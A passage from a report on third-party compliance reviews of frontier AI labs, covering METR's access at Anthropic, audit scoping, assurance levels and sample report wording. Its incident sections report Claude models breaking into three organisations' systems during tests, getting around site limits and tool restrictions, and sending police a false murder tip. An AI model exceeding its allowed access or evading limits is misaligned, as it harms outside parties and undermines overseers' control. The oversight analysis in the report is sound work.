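In its November work, METR set out to measure a rate of progress and judge a risk assessment. This comes closer to a compliance review than anything else published about a frontier developer, because the duties in a framework often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. But METR didn't list the procedures in Anthropic's policy and check whether staff had followed each one, as a compliance review would.

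### Access like an employee's

Anthropic separately agreed to give METR more access while METR was still working on its October assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff can talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

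Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle group of evaluators sees more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

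These terms address two problems that troubled Larkfield's reviewer. Reviewers who can walk around the office are more likely to hear about unwritten practices, such as engineers treating a coding assistant as part of testing, and are harder for a company to steer towards its tidiest records. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

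Reviewers who share an office with staff for a long time may become reluctant to embarrass them. METR takes no fee, which helps limit this risk. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR's published reviews cover other developers in less detail. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risks of misaligned AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers, who otherwise can't tell a small redaction from a crucial one.

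### The promised compliance reviews

Anthropic once promised almost exactly the kind of review this report has followed at Larkfield. In its 2024 policy, it committed to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, also provided for outside review in its 2025 framework.

Neither company, nor any other frontier developer, appears to have published a completed third-party compliance review by early December 2026. An unpublished review could exist and may have helped the company correct its mistakes, but it would give outsiders no assurance.

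Outside review has a different purpose in Anthropic's current policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, places it in the chapter on Risk Reports, so the reviewer examines the company's account of its risks. When Anthropic introduced this system in version 3.0, GovAI explained that the policy required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. GovAI considered "highly capable" a very high bar.

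Anthropic widened the arrangement in April with version 3.2, which, according to its record of policy updates, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its separate oversight body, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. This is useful because managers no longer have the only say over when outside reviews happen and who conducts them. But the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

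A review of a Risk Report might uncover a breach of procedure, but reviewers aren't required to look for one. Suppose Larkfield argued in a published report that Heron was harmless. An outside expert could read the report, rerun the biology tests and correctly agree, without learning that 240 people had used Heron before anyone approved it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company's practices meet new laws. Those laws don't require an outside compliance review. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A developer can meet that requirement without asking anyone to check whether it followed its own rules.

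The newest promise is broader and looser. Anthropic's October announcement refers to a White House accord on superintelligence in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Working with an evaluator who only measures a model's hacking skills would probably satisfy that wording, so the pledge may not lead to compliance reviews.

### Known and alleged departures

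Without those reviews, the public learns about broken procedures mostly from companies' own admissions and from outsiders who read documents carefully. Many of the known cases involve Anthropic, but it also publishes more about its mistakes than most developers, so the number of cases is a poor guide to which company has the worst record. Several of the cases below are safeguard failures rather than clear breaches of a framework.

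When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not fully met the requirements of the first. Staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and the policy had been unclear about where they should record changes to its provisional tests. Anthropic also thought it could have gotten slightly better performance from the models in some tests. It judged that these shortfalls had created minimal risk at most.

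An outside compliance reviewer could have found the delay in minutes by comparing the scheduled date with the date of the results, but nobody outside could have found it from public documents. The weak testing would have been harder to find, because records would show only that staff had run the tests. Only an expert would notice that a better method might have produced a higher score.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous content. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that the gap led it to raise its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A review of the policy would have confirmed only that Anthropic required filters. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed to compare a full list of where the models run with a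 list of where the filters run, or to send harmless test messages through each route and see which ones the filters caught.

A small random sample of messages could easily have missed the gap.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, based its complaint about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on the company's framework and the model's safety report, so it needed no inside access. The complaint also alleged a breach of SB 53, which OpenAI denied. A reviewer with inside access could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place at launch, but could not have settled the argument over the framework's wording.

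Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, has complained that the company created a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises his claim that the second document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Calvin's wider criticisms by pointing to costly decisions such as the company's support for SB 53 and its delay in releasing the model Mythos.

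Calvin was saying that the promise was weak, not that it had been broken, and anyone can check his claim by reading the two documents. But if a company names the narrower document as its framework under SB 53, the state may be able to fine it only for breaking that one. A reviewer who reports that a developer "follows its framework" should therefore say which document that means.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

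The remaining cases are about detection. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the test environment was misconfigured.

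Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

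Anthropic discovered the fourth incident when METR's request made it put together a complete set of records. A company preparing for a real compliance review would have to assemble many such sets, and might find a good share of its own mistakes before the reviewer arrived.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as serious, which is fairly reassuring because it did find all four that Anthropic already knew about. But Claude was checking Claude models, and an outside reviewer would want to read a random sample of the transcripts it had cleared, as well as some that the first scan had left out.

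The same kind of search led to the next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

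Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but included nothing about submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it.

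According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's later openness doesn't resolve that complaint, because most of the delay came before the company knew it had anything to report.

Legal deadlines would not have helped much here. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a false tip that ended up in a spam folder. Even for a far more serious event, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers it, so a developer with poor monitoring could take 72 days to notice an incident and still report it on time.

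With the agreement of one senior person, a reviewer could measure the delay directly by setting up a harmless website with a form, having a test agent submit the form against instructions, and timing how long the company took to notice. Ten minutes would be good evidence that monitoring of that route worked, and 72 days would show that it didn't, whatever the framework said about reporting.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also added new blocking measures to most evaluations and most internal use of agents, and reported that these measures stopped all the known cases in testing. That test was necessary but easy to pass, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. New kinds of unintended action would be a harder test, as would the evaluations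 and internal uses that the measures didn't yet cover.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related control that a reviewer could test in the same way. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier is supposed to block the action, end the task and alert a person. A reviewer could deliberately misconfigure a test environment, much as one was accidentally misconfigured before the break-ins, and check whether the classifier does all three. The reviewer should also ask who receives alerts overnight.

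## Choosing the scope of an AI safety review

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company and its auditor will have to decide how much of the company to examine. They have four main choices:

- a policy-only review, which tests high-level controls and nothing else
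- a fully paired review, which tests every high-level control together with the process-level controls meant to carry it out
- a process-and-model review, which tests procedures and the models themselves, but not the policies or leadership above them
- a staged review, which starts with high-level controls and adds paired tests where those controls aren't precise enough or a failure could do serious harm

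### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine the main decisions about a compliance review into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
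| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a light set of controls | Test a full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Effect of bad findings | No delays | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

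The minimalist package amounts to a policy-only review, and the comprehensive one is close to a fully paired review. Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could manage either of the two smaller packages for its first review.

Accounting firms are paired with AI specialists because neither has all the necessary skills. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the models, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews.

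A company can mix options from different packages, though some combinations waste money. An evaluation firm adds little if it sees only organisation charts and board minutes, which an accounting firm can read just as well. A company that eventually wants a full set of controls should start with a light set, because it can build on that.

Under the minimalist package, the reviewer sees the least informative evidence, the company picks the timing, and the public may learn only that an independent review took place. A company could announce that even after failing the review, and many people would take the announcement as good news.

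### Policies alone

The arguments for a policy-only review are mostly practical. Gomez and colleagues compare internal audits at different levels of an AI company, but outside reviewers face much the same trade-offs.

| Audit level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, such as tests for dangerous capabilities | Quickly | High | High |
| System, such as access controls and monitoring | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
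| Governance, such as board oversight and release decisions | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Slowly | High | Medium |

Governance audits look attractive because senior staff can answer most of the questions, few secrets leave the company, and the findings stay current for longer. They may be the only kind of review a small developer can afford, since some of the cost is fixed regardless of scope.

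A review limited to governance can miss security failures like those at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents. But investigators found that it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that governance audits can't establish whether technical safeguards work.

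Slow decay is also a limited advantage. A finding that Larkfield has a safety committee may stay true for years because it doesn't cover the things that change. The rating for combined audits is also open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues reason that controls at one level may reveal or make up for a failure at another, but any finding about a particular model will still go out of date when the model changes. Gomez and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on measurement.

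A review of documents alone can reach useful conclusions if its question is narrow enough. METR used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and still recommended improvements. Such a review can find faults in a test's design, but it can't confirm that staff ran the test properly.

### Processes and models alone

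A reviewer who skips the policies can argue that the danger comes from models, since a code of conduct doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Gomez and colleagues agree that model-level audits give the most direct evidence about that danger. A reviewer who has checked every release and tested the models might see little reason to spend a week reading board minutes.

Much of the new outside work at OpenAI examines its models and the safeguards around them. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work could uncover serious dangers, but none of it is designed to check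 whether managers put pressure on the people who approve releases.

Model tests may also reveal less than they appear to. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

A broader objection is the abstraction error, in which an auditor judges a whole company by one part of it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

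| What the auditor does | What the auditor misses | How it might happen at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the best-known system | A riskier system elsewhere | The customer version of Heron passes, but nobody checks the internal coding assistant |
| Tests one configuration | A later change that alters the risk | Engineers give Heron a new tool the following week |
| Tests each part separately | Dangerous combinations of safe parts | Heron refuses a harmful request, but completes it when software splits it into small steps |
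| Checks one security boundary | A weaker boundary | Customers can't get past the login system, but thieves can copy the model from a research server |

The last of these is a realistic worry, since thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together.

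Their argument counts equally against a policy-only review, because policies are also only one part of a company. But it doesn't require every review to test everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can focus on one area if the auditor relates its conclusions to the company as a whole. A narrow test is misleading only when someone draws a broad conclusion from it. Even if Heron passed its biology tests, for example, that wouldn't show that Larkfield is safe.

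### The price of pairing everything

A fully paired review avoids many of these mistakes. The reviewer doesn't have to guess where the problems are and can check each level against the other, which matters most when leaders might let staff falsify records. Companies are also easier to compare, because no reviewer has left out an inconvenient control.

Wider access can also protect a company from false accusations. If Larkfield's reviewer had seen the release log but not the written rule on overrides, Heron's launch might have looked like a breach. Homewood and colleagues warn about both undeserved passes, which create false confidence, and undeserved failures, which damage a company's reputation. Wider access makes both less likely, though it won't help if the reviewer is afraid of losing a client.

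Audit fees are modest for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a months-long audit covering company practices might cost $1 million or more. For a company at California's $500 million threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The company also has to spare staff for interviews and document requests, and some of them would otherwise be working on safety.

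Leaks are a more serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The study counted only incidents, so it can't show how often a review leads to a leak. Homewood and colleagues also report that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access sensitive data from the bank Capital One.

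A rough calculation can help a reviewer decide whether to add process-level tests to a high-level control. Suppose the tests cost $50,000 and cut the chance of an undetected failure from 10% to 4%. If Larkfield would fix whatever the reviewer found, the tests are worth their cost when the failure would do more than about $830,000 of damage ($50,000 / 0.06).

Suppose the extra access adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak costing $100 million. The expected cost is $100,000, twice the cost of the tests, and the break-even point rises to $2.5 million. The numbers are invented, but the risk of a leak can matter more than fees in a real review too. Pairing would be worthwhile for a control that keeps a dangerous model from reaching the public, but not for a minor training record.

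Companies can make leaks less likely by logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Brundage and colleagues favour secure test environments that also prevent the company from watching or influencing the auditor's tests. OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit, has tried such environments with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

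A compliance review usually requires access to less confidential information than a technical study of a model. To check the timing of Larkfield's releases, the reviewer needs file fingerprints, dates and the number of users, but not a copy of the model weights, which are probably the most dangerous thing to lose.

### What each assurance level can support

A wider review is worth paying for only if it supports a stronger conclusion. Brundage and colleagues attach example claims and rough costs to the four steps of their assurance scale, which they call AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

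| Level | Example of what an auditor could claim | What could still go unnoticed | Feasible, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release gate for this deployment | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
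| AAL-3, high | The auditor can see all major training runs, and found no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

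Anthropic has given METR employee-like access, which suggests that companies can now provide much of the access AAL-2 requires. No developer appears to have published a full audit at that level.

AAL-1, the lowest level, includes tests of a model, so a review of only Larkfield's policies would not meet it. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. An AAL-1 review's findings about a company's procedures apply mainly to the one system the auditor examined.

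### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the US campaign group Transparency Coalition, predicts that independent AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. The comparison works fairly well for a compliance review. Whether Larkfield approved a model before releasing it is a factual question, like whether it paid an invoice, and a reviewer can check against Larkfield's safety framework as a financial auditor checks against accounting rules.

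The comparison with accounting is weaker when auditors have to judge whether the rules are good enough. Accountants work to shared standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI audits, so two competent reviewers could agree on everything Larkfield did and still disagree about whether it was safe.

The lack of an agreed materiality threshold for AI is a smaller problem than it looks. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the US standard on audit reports that depart from a clean opinion, materiality doesn't depend entirely on size, and auditors also consider how significant an item is to the company and how many parts of the accounts it affects. Someone reviewing an AI system can likewise treat a fault as more serious if it affects every release.

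Even if a reviewer checked all twelve of Larkfield's releases and found no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above about 22% for the release gate, with 95% confidence. An accountant with thousands of similar invoices to check can rule out much lower rates.

A yearly review would come too late to prevent irreversible harm from a model. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. This would focus scrutiny where the risk is highest, but they expect companies to resist anything that could delay a launch.

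Nobody inspects AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors had relied on management reviews without checking their precision. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, and NPR reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Until such a body exists, a reviewer who wrongly relies on a high-level control alone may never learn of the mistake, so when in doubt it is safer to test the process-level controls too.

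### A staged review of Larkfield

A staged review follows the principle in paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 that auditors should give most attention to the areas of highest risk. Auditors don't have to test a control if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material error. In a safety review, skipping such controls leaves more time for the most important commitments.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to rank the risks before knowing where the problems are. If Larkfield's engineers had described their coding assistant as a testing tool, the reviewer might have ranked it low and missed the early use of Heron. Randomly checking areas ranked as low-risk gives the reviewer some chance of catching such mistakes. The contract should also let the reviewer widen the scope, or Larkfield could refuse further access when the findings became unfavorable.

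For Larkfield, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the conclusion that readers need, such as "Larkfield approved every frontier model before release".
2. List the failures that would make it false.
3. For each failure, decide whether a single control would catch it in time. If so, test that control and the information it relies on.
4. Test both levels if no control is precise enough, or if the failure could do severe or irreversible harm.
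5. Ask staff privately about pressure from their leaders, even if the records look good.
6. Check a few random items from the areas left out, and widen the review if any of them fails.
7. If Larkfield refuses access that a test requires, narrow the conclusion or withhold it.

| Possible failure | Is one control precise enough? | Possible harm | What the reviewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers receive an untested model | Yes, the release system | Irreversible | The release system, all 12 releases, overrides, and pressure on the people who approve models |
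| Staff widely use a model before approval | No | Severe | Access logs for every model, and whether managers explained the 50-person limit |
| A manager punishes someone who reported a danger | No | Serious, and it may silence others | The policy, old agreements and individual case files |
| An employee misses a refresher course on the code of conduct | Yes, a monthly check of the training list | Minor | The monthly check alone |

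For commitments A and B, the staged review is close to a fully paired one. It saves money on minor commitments and duplicate controls, such as the testers' own launch checklist. A company with dozens of minor commitments in its framework would save much more.

If Larkfield can't afford all this in its first year, it should at least allow a walkthrough of one release that the reviewer chooses, like the walkthrough that exposed the early use of Heron.

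### Limited assurance and restricted scope

The reviewer must then describe the result without overstating it. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, sets out two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the reviewer accepts a higher risk and states only whether they found anything suggesting a material problem. A limited assurance report must explain that the assurance it gives is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

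A review's level of assurance is separate from its scope. A reviewer could give reasonable assurance that Larkfield's board approved its framework, because documents can show this. The same reviewer might be able to give only limited assurance on a broader question, such as whether managers had retaliated against anyone. The IAASB allows different levels of assurance for different parts of one report, which suits a staged review.

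The wording of limited assurance can mislead if the reviewer has read only policies. "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that Larkfield released an untested model" would be true even if the reviewer had never looked at a release. The IAASB's standard requires even limited assurance to be meaningful, so the reviewer must examine some evidence that could reveal a breach.

Sometimes a company restricts what a reviewer can examine. Under paragraph .74 of the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors may give an opinion on a company's financial controls only if there were no restrictions on the scope of their work. Otherwise, they must withdraw or issue a disclaimer saying that they express no opinion and why. The disclaimer should not list the tests they completed, because the list might overshadow it. If those tests convinced the auditors that a material weakness exists, they must still report it.

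When the possible effects of a restriction are contained, the IAASB also lets the reviewer give a qualified conclusion, which is positive "except for" a particular matter. The PCAOB allows this for opinions on the accounts themselves, but auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client imposed a significant restriction. The exception also has to refer to the possible effects, not just the restriction. At Larkfield, readers would learn much more from "except for any early internal use that the missing logs might have revealed" than from "except for the missing logs".

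A review can have a narrow assignment without being restricted in scope. The PCAOB lets an auditor report on a balance sheet alone if the auditor has full access to the information behind it. By the same reasoning, Larkfield may hire someone to examine only its policies. But if it hires a reviewer to examine compliance and then withholds the access logs, it has restricted the scope.

A company that wants to hide its logs can order a policy-only review. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report list what the auditor excluded and why. The reviewer should also say who chose the scope. AI safety reviewers who aren't bound by accounting standards would have to adopt these rules voluntarily, unless the company required them in the contract.

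### Wording for two reports

A policy-only report on Larkfield might read:

> *Report on Larkfield's written safety policies*
>
> Larkfield asked us to examine its safety framework, its policy against retaliation and the board's approval of both. Larkfield chose this scope and gave us every document we requested within it. In our opinion, both policies were in force on 31 December, and the board had approved them. We did not examine model releases, access logs or individual complaints. We express no opinion on whether Larkfield follows these policies or whether they are enough to keep its models safe.

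The title matters because many people will read little else. Larkfield should also agree not to quote the opinion without the second paragraph.

A paired report on commitment B could go much further:

> *Report on Larkfield's testing and approval of frontier models, January to December*
>
> We examined whether Larkfield finished its dangerous-capability tests and approved the results before it released each frontier model to customers or put it into wide internal use. Larkfield did not restrict our work. We checked all 12 models, compared Larkfield's list of models with its computing bills, tested its release system, and privately interviewed the people who test and approve models. In our opinion, Larkfield kept its commitment on customer releases for all 12 models but did not keep its commitment on internal use, because it gave 240 staff access to the Heron model on 9 March, nine days before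 approving it. We found no other breach. Larkfield chose the tests and defined wide use as access for more than 50 staff, and we express no opinion on whether those choices are adequate. Larkfield's controls may change, so our findings do not show that it will keep this commitment in future.

If Larkfield had withheld the logs of its research servers, the reviewer could still report on customer releases, but would have to replace the paragraph on internal use:

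> Larkfield did not let us see the access logs for its research servers, so we express no opinion on whether staff used models widely internally before Larkfield approved them.
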